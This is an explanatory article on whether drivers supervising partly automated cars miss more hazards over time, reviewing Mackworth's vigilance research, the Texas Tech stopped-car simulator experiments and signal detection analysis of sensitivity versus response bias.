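# Do drivers of automated cars miss more hazards the longer the automation runs?

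## What the driver of a partly automated car must watch for

Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over if the car fails to deal with something. This works only if the driver notices the failure, and a car may run for hours before it fails. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare events tend to miss more of them the longer they watch. The concern is that drivers supervising automation will do the same.

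In driving simulators, drivers miss more hazards the longer the automation runs. Drivers in a 2018 experiment became worse at telling hazards from harmless events over 40 minutes of automated driving, and *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) lists several other studies with similar results. How far these results apply to real driving is disputed. Hazards are far more frequent in a simulator than on a highway, which should keep drivers watchful, but nobody can get hurt in a simulator, which should make them careless. Because these differences should have opposite effects, the simulator results alone don't show how much drivers' ability to spot hazards declines on a real road.

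### Who watches the road

The car industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association, that sorts cars into six levels of automation. The table follows the summary in *Underload on the Road* (2021), in which psychologists at Tufts University review research on drivers' vigilance.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
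| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and car | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver |
| 4 | High automation | Car | Car | Car |
| 5 | Full automation | Car | Car | Car |

At Level 2 the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without any prompt. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may read or type until the car issues a take-over request, a signal to resume control. *Underload on the Road* discusses Levels 1 to 3 together, since a human is the fallback in all of them. That grouping is too coarse for the question of missed hazards, because a Level 3 driver has no duty to look for hazards.

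The dangerous case at Level 2 is the silent failure, in which the automation fails without warning. For example, the car may miss an object in the road ahead and give no warning because it has not detected the error. Nothing changes inside the cabin, so the driver can notice the failure only by watching the road.

When traffic ahead slows, a partly automated car usually slows too, and the driver doesn't need to do anything. The driver must act when the car isn't reacting to a hazard, but for the first moment or so this looks the same as a hazard to which the car is about to react. A driver who waits to see whether the car will react uses up some of the time left for braking. So besides watching the road, the driver must keep judging what the car will do next.

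At Level 3, the driver has to be able to take over when the car gives a warning. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on the regulation of autonomous driving, said in a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE in February 2026 that the car must detect that it needs a human, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver takes over. He put that time at six seconds at least, and probably much longer. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 167 metres in six seconds. If the car misses a hazard, it gives no warning, and the driver may be typing an email, as Level 3 allows. Safety at Level 3 therefore depends on the car's own detection and on how quickly people can return to driving, while a driver's declining watchfulness is a problem at Level 2.

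According to the same report, almost all the assisted-driving systems on the market in February 2026 were Level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have offered Level 3 in the United States, had recently halted its programme because low speed limits, restricted conditions and geographic boundaries held down demand. China's government had cleared a Level 3 car for the first time in December 2025. Ford, General Motors and Honda have announced Level 3 plans, but Ford's starting date is 2028. A buyer in late 2026 is therefore very likely still choosing among systems that require the driver to watch the road. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of new cars sold in 2025 would have partial automation.

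### Mackworth's clock

Vigilance means keeping attention on a task for a long time to detect rare and unpredictable events. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) give the example of driving down a long, straight highway with hardly any traffic. They use "sustained attention" for busier tasks, such as driving through a city at rush hour, though many authors use the two terms interchangeably. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, as a vigilance task goes on. Time on task is how long a person has been doing the task without a break, regardless of the time of day or how long they have been awake. It is zero when a driver switches on the automation, even after a full day's work.

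The research began with British airmen who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar in the Second World War. As a watch went on, they missed more and more of the blips on their screens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on workload, notes that they had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory task that reproduced the tedium of the radar watch but few of its other features.

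Observers watched a six-inch black pointer move around a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to report it. Arrabito, Abel and Lam report in *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* that there were twelve double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour watch, between 45 seconds and ten minutes apart, or about one movement in 150. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives twelve in 20 minutes. The figures would agree if each half-hour had one ten-minute gap and the twelve jumps fell in the other 20 minutes.

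*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the drop drastic, so the accounts agree more on the shape of the decline than on its severity. When Mackworth gave observers a half-hour rest after half an hour at the clock, their detection recovered fully. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging them to try harder, also improved detection sharply. Telling them in advance to expect more signals during a coming period of special danger made no difference.

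Later experimenters found the same early drop with many other tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the task, with at least half of it in the first 15. If drivers decline at the same rate, most of the loss would occur within an ordinary commute.

Teichner (1972) was an early sceptic about the size of the decrement. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, he gathered the results of 37 studies and complained that it was "more presumed than established". None of the studies met his original standards. Few had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and many had averaged detection over 10 to 30 minutes at a time, which hides the period when performance changes fastest. After relaxing his criteria, he did find a loss. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, it was small and essentially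 over in about 35 minutes. With moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, it was larger, and Teichner assumed that tired eyes explained the difference. If he was right, the clock test overstates how much attention itself declines.

### How far a supervised drive resembles the clock

In a vigilance task, an observer with little else to do watches for a long time for rare signals that come at unpredictable times. Rarity and irregularity each impair performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews experiments in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were frequent, and responded faster and more accurately when the intervals between signals were regular.

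Supervising a partly automated car on a quiet highway has all of these features, some to a greater degree than Mackworth's clock test. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of one advanced system on real roads in which drivers needed to interact with the car only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two to four hours at 65 miles an hour. Mackworth's observers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average. The driver cannot know when the next intervention will come, the scenery hardly changes, and the car makes the small corrections of steering and speed that would otherwise keep the driver occupied.

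The driver's task is less like Mackworth's in other respects. His observers watched for a pointer that moved two steps instead of one, so they knew exactly what a signal looked like and where it would appear. A driver must watch for hazards that may take any form and come from any direction, and this uncertainty about place makes detection harder. But a stopped lorry is much easier to see than the pointer's double step, and it stays in view. Observers detect large, long-lasting signals more reliably, and their performance is steadier over time when signals are strong.

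Laboratory studies disagree about whether detection declines over time when people watch several sources at once. In one study, the performance of people who monitored three displays began to decline from the first signal. Others used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* leaves this conflict unresolved, and it matters for cars because a road scene also has many sources. It matters more as Level 2 systems move into cities, where pedestrians and traffic lights give the driver much more to watch. The comparison with the clock fits best on an empty highway, and extending it to a busy street requires evidence from driving itself.

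### Other reasons for missing a hazard

Suppose a van has broken down in the lane ahead and the car does not react. If a rested driver who is still trying to watch would have spotted the van five minutes into the trip but misses it after forty, the cause is the vigilance decrement. A driver going home from a night shift with drooping eyelids may miss the van for lack of sleep, and could have missed it just as easily after five minutes. A driver who is reading a text message misses it because of distraction, no matter how rested the driver is or how short the trip.

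Complacency means checking the automation too little because it has worked well so far. For example, a driver whose car has stopped behind every queue for a year may no longer look up to see whether it will stop behind the next one. This habit depends on the car's record and builds over months, so the driver already has it in the first minute of a trip. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, depends on how long the driver has been keeping watch this time.

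Sleepiness is the hardest of these to distinguish from the decrement, because a dull task makes people drowsy. Hemmerich and colleagues separate arousal, the general bodily state of being awake and reactive, from vigilance, which is directed at a particular object. They consider the decrement a failure to keep attention on that object, and say that low arousal can contribute to this failure but is distinct from it. Mackworth's results support this view, because his observers detected signals as well after a rest break as they had at the start, even though they had been awake for longer.

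On a real trip, the causes of missed hazards are hard to separate. Drivers use their phones more when the automation is on, and a long, uneventful hour can make a driver sleepier, more trusting and less attentive all at once. More missed hazards in the fortieth minute than in the fifth would therefore not be enough to prove a vigilance decrement. Daydreaming is hard to classify. The driver is thinking about something else, though not using a phone, and *Underload on the Road* treats such mind-wandering as one possible cause of the decrement.

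### Eyes off the road, and eyes on it

Drivers cannot see a hazard on the road while they are looking at a touchscreen, and automation makes them look away more. In one study that Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite, drivers looked away from the road 24% of the time when they drove manually and 36% of the time when the automation was on.

A driver can also look straight at the van and not notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the original demonstration, most people counting the passes in a filmed ball game failed to see a woman with an umbrella walk through the players. In a driving simulator study, people who talked on a mobile phone looked at roadside billboards as often as people who did not, but recognised fewer of them in a surprise test afterwards.

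Jalal Eddine and colleagues used the billboard method to test whether automation has the same effect. Their 27 volunteers each drove on a simulated highway for about ten minutes manually and about ten minutes with partial automation. With the automation on, they were more likely to look at the billboards and more likely to recognise them later. Towards the end of the automated drive they looked at the billboards less, but their recognition did not decline, so automation had evidently not dulled their perception in general. The researchers suspect that the volunteers looked at the roadside with attention they would otherwise have given to supervising the car. This is plausible, but the drives contained no hazards that could have tested it, and ten minutes is short for a study of vigilance.

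Laboratory work suggests that people detect less over time partly because they look away and partly for reasons unrelated to where they look. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when observers cannot look away from a visual display, detection rises to the level found in listening tasks, so some of the usual loss must come from looking away. But Arrabito and colleagues report that Mackworth also found a decline when people listened for sounds, which the direction of gaze can hardly explain.

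A count of missed signals doesn't show why a driver missed them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, observe that falling asleep, looking away and daydreaming all appear in the data as a stretch of the watch with fewer responses of any kind. To find out why a driver missed a hazard, an experimenter must record where the driver was looking as well as whether the driver responded.

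## Counting missed hazards over a 40-minute simulated drive

Eric Greenlee, Pat DeLucia and David Newton, psychologists at Texas Tech University, tested whether people who supervise an automated car miss more hazards as a drive goes on. In a 40-minute simulated drive, they showed young adults a long series of cars stopped at intersections and counted how many of the dangerous ones each person reported. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), which describes their first experiment, reported that the detection rate fell and responses slowed as the drive went on. A follow-up, *Effects of Demands on Hazard Detection Performance* (2019), used 60 drivers and varied how demanding the monitoring was. Detection declined again, but the size of the decline is uncertain, partly because each driver met few hazards in any ten minutes.

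### The stopped-car task

Participants in the 2019 study sat in a closet-sized space with a steering wheel and pedals, according to KTTZ's *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars*, a radio report for which two of the researchers gave interviews. Three 27-inch monitors, covering 135 degrees of the view, showed a straight two-lane road in fog. The simulated car drove itself at 60 miles an hour. According to Rice University's press release *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), the researchers told participants that they would not need the wheel or pedals and that their job was to watch for a kind of hazard that automated cars could not detect.

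Cars waited at the intersections along the road. Most stood clear of the participant's lane, but a few stuck out 1.25 feet (38 centimetres) into it. These were the hazards, and participants had to press a button for each one and do nothing for the other cars.

Each stopped car was in view for 325 milliseconds, during which the automated car travelled 29 feet. Even a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss one, so the number of misses is a sensitive measure of how continuously a participant was watching. If the stopped cars had been visible from far off, a participant could have looked up every few seconds and still noticed them all.

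The harmless cars let experimenters calculate a false alarm rate alongside the detection rate, which they could not do if hazards were the only events. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding* (2023), distinguish two kinds of vigilance task. In an identification task, signals appear at random times and nothing else requires a decision. In a discrimination task, events arrive at fairly regular intervals and the observer must pick out the few that are signals. The stopped-car task is a discrimination task, so a participant who presses for every car will catch every hazard but will also produce a false alarm at nearly every intersection.

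During practice before the drive, one car in ten was dangerous, and participants received feedback on their responses. During the 40-minute drive, about one car in 19 (5.33%) was dangerous, and participants received no feedback. The researchers did not tell participants how long the drive would last. They compared detection rates across the drive's four ten-minute periods.

Level 2 drivers also have to judge what their car is going to do, and this procedure tests that very little. The participants knew that the automation could not detect the badly stopped cars, so they had no reason to wait and see whether it would react. Their misses mainly show how well they watched the road.

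### The decline in the 2018 experiment

Twenty-two young adults took part in the 2018 experiment. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start, and took longer to detect the ones they did notice. The abstract describes the fall as precipitous but gives no detection rates, so the 30% could be a relative fall or a fall in percentage points.

The two readings give similar results because detection starts high. Greenlee told KTTZ that people in this line of research begin by detecting 80 or 90 percent of the hazards. If detection starts at 90%, a relative fall of 30% brings it to 63%, and a fall of 30 percentage points brings it to 60%. If it starts at 80%, the results are 56% and 50%. On either reading, drivers who at first missed one or two hazards in ten were missing roughly four or five in ten by the end.

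Greenlee and colleagues also report that participants' ratings showed the monitoring to be demanding and distressing, and that participants struggled to stay engaged with it. *Underload on the Road* lists a workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, among the study's measures, along with questions about engagement. People use the index to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

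The high workload ratings are odd, given that the drivers only sat and watched. *Underload on the Road* finds that drivers often report a lower workload after a partly automated drive than after a manual one. The stopped-car task probably takes more effort than ordinary supervision, because drivers must judge a new car every few seconds and can't make up for a lapse by looking again. The ratings are good evidence that this task is tiring, but weaker evidence that an hour on an empty highway would feel the same.

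All 22 participants did the same task, so the experiment could show that detection falls with time but not that automation caused the decline. People driving manually might have missed just as many badly stopped cars by the fortieth minute. The team left that comparison for later work.

### Faster events and less predictable places

In 2019 the researchers varied how often stopped cars appeared (15 or 30 a minute) and whether the side of the road they appeared on was predictable. This gave four conditions, the easiest with 15 cars a minute on a predictable side and the hardest with 30 a minute on an unpredictable side. Each of the 60 participants made one 40-minute drive, so an equal split would put 15 drivers in each condition.

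Drivers' detection of hazards fell mostly between the first and second ten minutes. By the end of the drive, it had fallen by 20 percentage points in the hardest condition and 6 in the easiest. Rice University gives the range as 7 to 21 percent, and the small difference may come from rounding. The early drop matches the pattern seen in the laboratory.

The interaction between time and condition, which tests whether the rate of decline differs between conditions, was not significant. The gap between 20 points and 6 is therefore compatible with a similar underlying decline in all four conditions, plus chance variation. This result does not support Newton's statement in an interview with KTTZ that raising the demands of watching produced a greater decline.

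Mishler and Chen summarise the result more cautiously, saying that detection was worse when the monitoring demands were higher. That could be true even if every group declined at the same rate. This matters because the researchers used the effect of demand to argue that overload causes the decline, and a faster decline under higher demand would support that argument much better than worse detection overall does.

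Drivers missed hazards from the beginning. According to a Rice University release, the success rate in the first ten minutes was at best close to 88 percent, meaning that all drivers missed at least some hazards. But if 88 percent is a group average, some drivers may have caught every hazard while others missed several. Even at that rate, drivers missed about one hazard in eight before their performance declined.

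False alarms, or presses for harmless cars, also fell over the drive. Participants may simply have become less willing to press for any car, which would raise the count of missed hazards even if they noticed just as many.

### How much one missed car matters

One driver's detection rate over ten minutes is imprecise because it is based on very few hazards. The following table shows the number of hazards, calculated from the event rates and the 5.33% share of dangerous cars.

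| | 15 cars a minute | 30 cars a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between stopped cars at 60 mph | 352 feet | 176 feet |
| Stopped cars in 40 minutes | 600 | 1,200 |
| Dangerous cars in 40 minutes | 32 | 64 |
| Dangerous cars in ten minutes | 8 | 16 |
| Change in a driver's ten-minute score from one miss | 12.5 points | 6.25 points |

In the slower condition, each missed hazard lowers a driver's score for a ten-minute period by 12.5 percentage points. The 6-point fall in the easiest condition is about half a hazard per driver, and the 20-point fall in the hardest condition is a little over three hazards out of 16.

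Averaging over a group makes the figures steadier. Suppose the easiest condition had 15 drivers, who together met 120 dangerous cars in each ten-minute period. A 6-point fall in the detection rate would then mean about seven extra misses across the whole group. If every car has the same chance *p* of detection, the standard error of a detection rate over *n* cars is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 3.0 points for a rate of 88% and 3.5 points for 82%, so the difference between two such periods has a standard error of about 4.6 points. A 6-point fall is 1.3 times that, and chance alone would produce a fall at least as large roughly one time in ten.

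In the hardest condition, the group would meet 240 dangerous cars per period. The standard error of the fall in the detection rate would be below 5 points whatever the starting rate, so a fall of 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a decline is therefore strong in the hardest condition but weak in the easiest condition taken alone. If anything, this calculation understates the uncertainty, because it ignores differences in how much individual drivers decline, and each group has only 15 drivers.

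The small counts also make it hard to tell when detection fell. Ten-minute periods are at the short end of the range that Teichner criticised, but they are still too long to show whether detection fell steadily from the first minute or dropped suddenly after the tenth. Five-minute periods would each contain only four hazards for a driver in the slower condition, so a single miss would lower that driver's detection rate for the period by 25 percentage points.

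Mishler and Chen addressed the problem by testing more people. They showed 117 students at Old Dominion University a video of a 45-minute automated drive, with an oncoming vehicle passing about every two seconds. The students had to press the spacebar when they saw a vehicle cross the centre line, which 68 of the 1,350 vehicles did. Hazards therefore made up about 5% of the vehicles, close to the Texas Tech figure, with 17 in each quarter of the data. The average detection rate was 98.7% in the first quarter, then 96.6%, 93.4% and 93.8%. (These averages include some students who answered spoken questions during the drive.) The fall of about 5 points is less than one hazard per person, but with so many participants it was clearly significant.

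The same data suggest that some students declined much more than others. In the last quarter, the standard deviation of their detection rates was 10 points. If every student had had the same 93.8% chance of catching each hazard, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 6. Some students had probably declined a good deal and others hardly at all. This is more dangerous than an average drop of 5 points suggests, because a driver who misses one hazard in four is a danger even if most other drivers miss none.

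Responses also slowed, from an average of 1,028 milliseconds in the first quarter to 1,114 in the last. A car at 60 miles an hour travels between seven and eight feet in the extra 86 milliseconds. That distance could occasionally determine whether two cars collide, but the delay matters much less than failing to notice the hazard at all.

### What the design choices cost

Before the Texas Tech experiments, Cabrall and colleagues (2016) had found little overlap between the well-known vigilance decrement and the tasks experimenters used to study vigilance in driving. The stopped-car task increases that overlap by making a drive more like Mackworth's clock, with drivers watching a regular stream of similar events for a small difference. This design also causes most of the task's weaknesses as a model of driving.

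The hazards are far more frequent than on real roads because presenting them at a realistic rate would take too long. In the faster condition a dangerous car appeared every 37.5 seconds on average, or about every five-eighths of a mile, and in the slower condition every mile and a quarter. At the rate of one intervention every 150 to 250 miles found for a real system, presenting 16 hazards would take 2,400 to 4,000 miles, or 40 to 67 hours in the simulator at 60 miles an hour, for a single measurement. *Underload on the Road* warns that staging only a few hazards gives a statistical test little power, and cites a study with 30 participants and two critical events per drive that found no significant difference between automated and manual driving.

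The high frequency of events could distort the result in either direction. If frequent hazards keep drivers watchful, the task understates the decline on a quiet road. But drivers also have to judge a harmless car every two or four seconds, which they wouldn't have to do on an empty highway. If that wears them out, the task overstates the decline. The 2019 results give some support to the second possibility, since detection was poorer when the demands were higher, but we can't tell from them what would happen at one event an hour.

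Drivers saw each hazard only briefly, so the absolute numbers are hard to apply to hazards that stay in view longer. A broken-down van on a clear, straight road may be visible for many seconds, and a driver who has been daydreaming can still notice it in the last few. In the stopped-car task, a long blink may be enough to miss the hazard. *Underload on the Road* lists no eye tracking among the measures of the 2018 experiment, so there is no way to tell where participants were looking when they missed a hazard. In later work, the team gave drivers a longer view.

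The difficulty of the judgement may matter. *Underload on the Road* covers two other simulator tasks, one in which drivers had to respond to a particular billboard and one in which they had to respond to red cars. Neither study found that responses slowed significantly during the automated drive, although both found signs of declining vigilance in other measures. A red car is easy to tell from a blue one, but a car 15 inches over a line looks much like a car just behind it, especially when seen in fog for a third of a second. This comparison is only suggestive, because the billboard drive lasted ten minutes, which may have been too short, and because it concerns response speed, while the strongest Texas Tech results concern misses.

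Pressing a button is a poor substitute for braking, but it means everyone in a condition meets the same number of hazards over the same 40 minutes. A participant who braked would change the car's speed and therefore the timing of all later events. One who failed to brake might crash, and experimenters usually stop a simulated drive after a crash, so the worst drivers would have the shortest records.

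The task measures whether drivers notice hazards, but not whether they avoid them. No driver could have avoided these cars after seeing them. Presses in Mishler and Chen's similar task took about a second, and by then a car going 60 miles an hour is some 60 feet past the point where a 325-millisecond glimpse ends. A needless press also has no consequence, while braking hard for a harmless car on a real highway may cause a collision from behind. People might act more slowly, or want more certainty first, when the action is real.

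The samples were narrow, with young adults in 2018 and Texas Tech students in 2019. Most of Mishler and Chen's participants, whose average age was 20.5, were probably students too. Students are easy to recruit, and results vary less among people of similar age and experience, which helps when the groups are small. But buyers of new cars with partial automation are mostly older. They have had more years to learn where hazards come from, and some of them see less well in fog. It isn't obvious which would matter more, and the 2018 and 2019 experiments can't show whether a 50-year-old would decline faster or more slowly than a 20-year-old.

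Keeping the length of the drive secret prevents participants from pacing themselves or rallying near the end, which could hide part of the decline. Real drivers, however, usually know roughly how long a trip will take, and they can stop for coffee. Participants who don't know when the drive will end may become bored and discouraged sooner, so the secrecy could exaggerate the decline, although nothing in the results shows that it did.

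The practice session raises the most serious doubt about what the count means. One car in ten was dangerous during practice, but only one in 19 was during the drive. Someone who expects a hazard at every tenth intersection will at first press readily in doubtful cases, then less readily after finding that hazards are rarer. Without feedback, participants also cannot correct their idea of how far over the line is too far. Both effects would probably appear early in the drive, when detection fell most in the 2019 study, and the first would reduce false alarms as well as detections.

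Mishler and Chen considered this explanation for their own results, because their hazards were also more frequent in practice (three a minute) than in the main drive (1.7 a minute), but they doubted that it fully explained them. All their participants had the same practice, yet those who answered occasional general-knowledge questions during the drive became less reluctant to respond in its second half than the others did. Adjustment to rarer hazards alone should have affected everyone alike. False alarms also showed no significant change over time, unlike those at Texas Tech in 2019. This makes adjustment alone a less likely explanation in their experiment, but the question remains open for the stopped-car task, where hits and false alarms both fell.

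## Telling poorer detection from greater reluctance to respond

A driver can miss more hazards without becoming worse at recognizing them. Late in the stopped-car drive, one participant may no longer be able to tell a badly parked car from a well parked one. Another may still suspect that a car is over the line but want to be surer before pressing the button, having passed hundreds of harmless cars. Detection rates fall in both cases, but false alarms can help distinguish them, because the second participant will also press the button for fewer harmless cars.

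In the 2019 experiment, hits and false alarms both fell, so the participants had very probably become more reluctant to respond. The researchers concluded that the participants had also become worse at telling the cars apart, but this is less certain because the researchers' measure can fall when only reluctance has changed. Several later laboratory studies attribute most of the vigilance decrement to greater reluctance to respond and to moments when people stop attending altogether.

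### Two curves and a cutoff

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have used signal detection theory to distinguish poorer detection from greater reluctance to respond. The theory classifies each event by whether a signal was present and whether the observer responded.

| | Driver presses | Driver does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous car | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless car | False alarm | Correct rejection |

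The hit rate, H, is the same as the detection rate, and F is the false alarm rate. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F contain all the information in the table.

The theory assumes that each car gives the driver some amount of evidence of danger, here an impression of how far it sticks out. That impression varies even between cars parked in the same place, because of the fog and because the eye and brain don't register a scene the same way each time. The impressions left by harmless cars form one bell curve, and those left by dangerous cars form another, higher on the scale. Where the curves overlap, the driver can mistake one kind of car for the other. The driver presses whenever the evidence exceeds some cutoff.

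Sensitivity is how far apart the two curves lie. Response bias is where the driver puts the cutoff. The usual measures are d′ (pronounced "d prime") for sensitivity and c for the cutoff, or criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(88%) is 1.17 and z(5%) is −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the driver is guessing. A c of 0 puts the cutoff halfway between the two curves, and a positive c means the driver is conservative, with a higher cutoff that requires more evidence before responding.

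Both formulas assume normal curves of equal width. The Texas Tech team used two alternatives that researchers often describe as free of this assumption. For H at or above F, they are:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

A′ measures sensitivity, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. B″D measures bias, from −1 for a driver who responds at the slightest suspicion to 1 for one who hardly ever responds.

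### An invented driver

In this invented example, a driver presses for 88% of the dangerous cars and 5% of the harmless ones in the first ten minutes. By the last ten minutes, the hit rate is 68% and the false alarm rate is 2%. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the driver had become more reluctant to press, with false alarms falling to 2%, but had kept the same d′.

| Invented driver | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | A′ | B″D |
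|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 88% | 5% | 2.82 | 0.23 | 0.954 | 0.44 |
| Last ten minutes | 68% | 2% | 2.52 | 0.79 | 0.911 | 0.92 |
| More caution only | 78% | 2% | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.937 | 0.87 |

Extra caution alone would have lowered hits to about 78%, so it explains roughly half of the 20-point loss, and poorer sensitivity explains the other half. This split depends on the order of the calculation. If sensitivity had fallen first, with false alarms still at 5%, hits would have dropped to 81%, so sensitivity would account for 7 points and caution for 13. Both contribute in either order, but giving an exact percentage for each would be misleading.

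In the last row of the table, the driver tells the cars apart exactly as well as at the start, but A′ has fallen from 0.954 to 0.937. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that A′ also relies on hidden assumptions about the shape of the evidence distributions. If the bell curves describe drivers correctly, a researcher who relies on A′ can mistake greater reluctance to respond for a loss of sensitivity.

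### Sensitivity and caution in the 2019 experiment

Sensitivity, measured by A′, declined over the 40-minute drive (F = 3.43, p = .025), and drivers became more reluctant to respond (F = 11.32, p < .001). The statistic F, which is unrelated to the false alarm rate, compares the differences between the four ten-minute periods with the variation expected from chance, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if nothing had really changed. The change in reluctance, or response bias, was clearer than the change in sensitivity. Time on task accounted for 17% of the variation in bias and 6% of the variation in sensitivity, counting only the variation due to time on task and the variation the analysis left unexplained.

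The rate at which cars appeared also affected both measures. Drivers who met 30 cars a minute were less sensitive and more reluctant to respond than those who met 15. Some of the extra misses at the faster rate were therefore probably due to this reluctance.

Participants who got used to more frequent hazards in practice would have become more reluctant to respond during the drive, and signal detection theory indicates by how much. For a driver trying to make as few mistakes as possible, the best value of c under the bell-curve model is the natural logarithm of the ratio of harmless to dangerous cars, divided by d′. That ratio rose from nine in practice to nearly 18 in the drive, which raises the best c for the invented driver by 0.24. (Treating a miss as worse than a false alarm lowers the cutoff in both cases but leaves the rise the same.) Starting from 88% hits and 5% false alarms, a driver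 who made that adjustment would end with about 82% hits and 3% false alarms. That 6-point loss in hits is as large as the whole decline in the easiest condition of the 2019 experiment, and it occurs without any change in the driver's ability to tell dangerous cars from harmless ones.

Real people may not adjust so precisely, but there is evidence that they do adjust. In 1978 the psychologist A. Craig argued that observers try to report signals about as often as they believe signals occur. According to Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Craig regarded this habit as an unfortunate result of poor training. A practice session with hazards at the true rate would have removed the problem, but participants would have seen very few hazards in four minutes.

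The Texas Tech researchers accepted that practice might explain the growing caution but argued that it could not explain the fall in sensitivity. But the cutoff affects A′, which can fall even when a driver has only become more cautious, so the significant decline in A′ is weaker evidence of poorer detection than it appears. An analysis with d′ would have been a useful check, although d′ has its own difficulties.

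Perfect scores need adjusting because z(100%) is infinite and B″D is undefined for a driver who catches every hazard and never gives a false alarm. In the 2019 experiment, about 14% of the detection scores were 100%, and about 11% of the false alarm scores were 0%. The researchers adjusted these by a common convention that amounts to adding half an error. For N cars, a score of 0% becomes 100%/(2N), and a score of 100% becomes 100% − 100%/(2N). With 16 dangerous cars in ten minutes, a perfect detection score becomes 96.9%, and with 284 harmless cars, a false alarm rate of zero becomes 0.2%.

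Drivers in the slower condition met only 8 dangerous cars per period, so the same rule would have turned their perfect scores into 93.8%. They would have looked less sensitive only because they had fewer chances to make a mistake. To avoid this, the researchers applied the replacement values from the faster condition to everyone. This was sensible, but about one in seven hit scores and one in nine false-alarm scores still depend partly on a conventional replacement value.

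Drivers in the 2018 experiment took longer to respond as the drive went on, but Klein and Feltmate note that a loss of sensitivity and a more conservative criterion should both slow responses, so response times alone can't distinguish the two. Hits in that experiment fell while false alarms stayed level. This suggests a loss of sensitivity, unless false alarms were already too rare to fall any further.

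### Sixty years of disagreement

Researchers disagreed about sensitivity (d′) as soon as they applied signal detection theory to vigilance. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to respond as a watch went on, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock whose hand occasionally paused, found that d′ fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in the first study, so there was no decrement to explain. But Broadbent and Gregory again found no fall in d′ in 1965, and when John Swets, one of the theory's developers, reviewed the field in the 1970s, he described more than ten studies with the same result.

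A rule Parasuraman proposed in 1979 could reconcile the findings. He concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come rapidly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Otherwise, detections decline over time because the observer's criterion changes. In the simulator, the stopped cars came rapidly, and participants may have had to remember what a well-parked car looked like, though they could compare each car with the edge of the lane. Neither condition holds on a quiet highway, where little happens and a hazard is usually obvious. If Parasuraman was right, a loss of sensitivity in the simulator might not carry over to such a road.

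In 1995, See, Howe, Warm and Dember pooled 42 studies and found a large and consistent loss of sensitivity. For two decades this was the strongest evidence that watching for a long time makes people worse at telling signals from harmless events.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed that conclusion in 2016. Their main objection was that false alarm rates in vigilance tasks are often near zero. When people grow more cautious, hits and false alarms should both fall, but false alarms that are already at zero can't. If hits fall while false alarms don't change, the formula gives a lower sensitivity, even if people have only become more cautious.

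Another invented driver shows the size of the error. This driver detects hazards very well, with a true d′ of 4, but becomes more reluctant to respond, so hits fall from 88% to 68% and the true false alarm rate falls from 0.24% to 0.02%. Among 284 harmless cars, we would expect less than one false alarm in the first period and practically none in the last, so the driver may well make none in either. The usual correction then replaces both zeros with 0.18%, and the calculated d′ falls from 4.1 to 3.4 although the true d′ is still 4.

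To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues needed a task with more false alarms. People watched a stream of words online for 12 minutes and responded only to the names of four-legged animals. In one condition the stream also contained 50 lures, the names of animals without four legs, which people often mistook for targets. An ordinary analysis of all the words showed the familiar loss of sensitivity. When the researchers counted only the false alarms to lures, they found that people had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive.

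Fraulini and colleagues objected that the lures created a third kind of event, so the observers' decisions no longer fitted a model with two curves. They added that participants still had to read many ordinary words between the lures, which could have tired them. Results with word meanings may also differ from results with sights and sounds, which supplied most of the earlier evidence. Participants took the test at home, and nobody knew what else they were doing at the time. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that criteria shift, but they thought it premature to abandon loss of sensitivity as an explanation, since very low false alarm rates distort measures of bias as well as measures of sensitivity.

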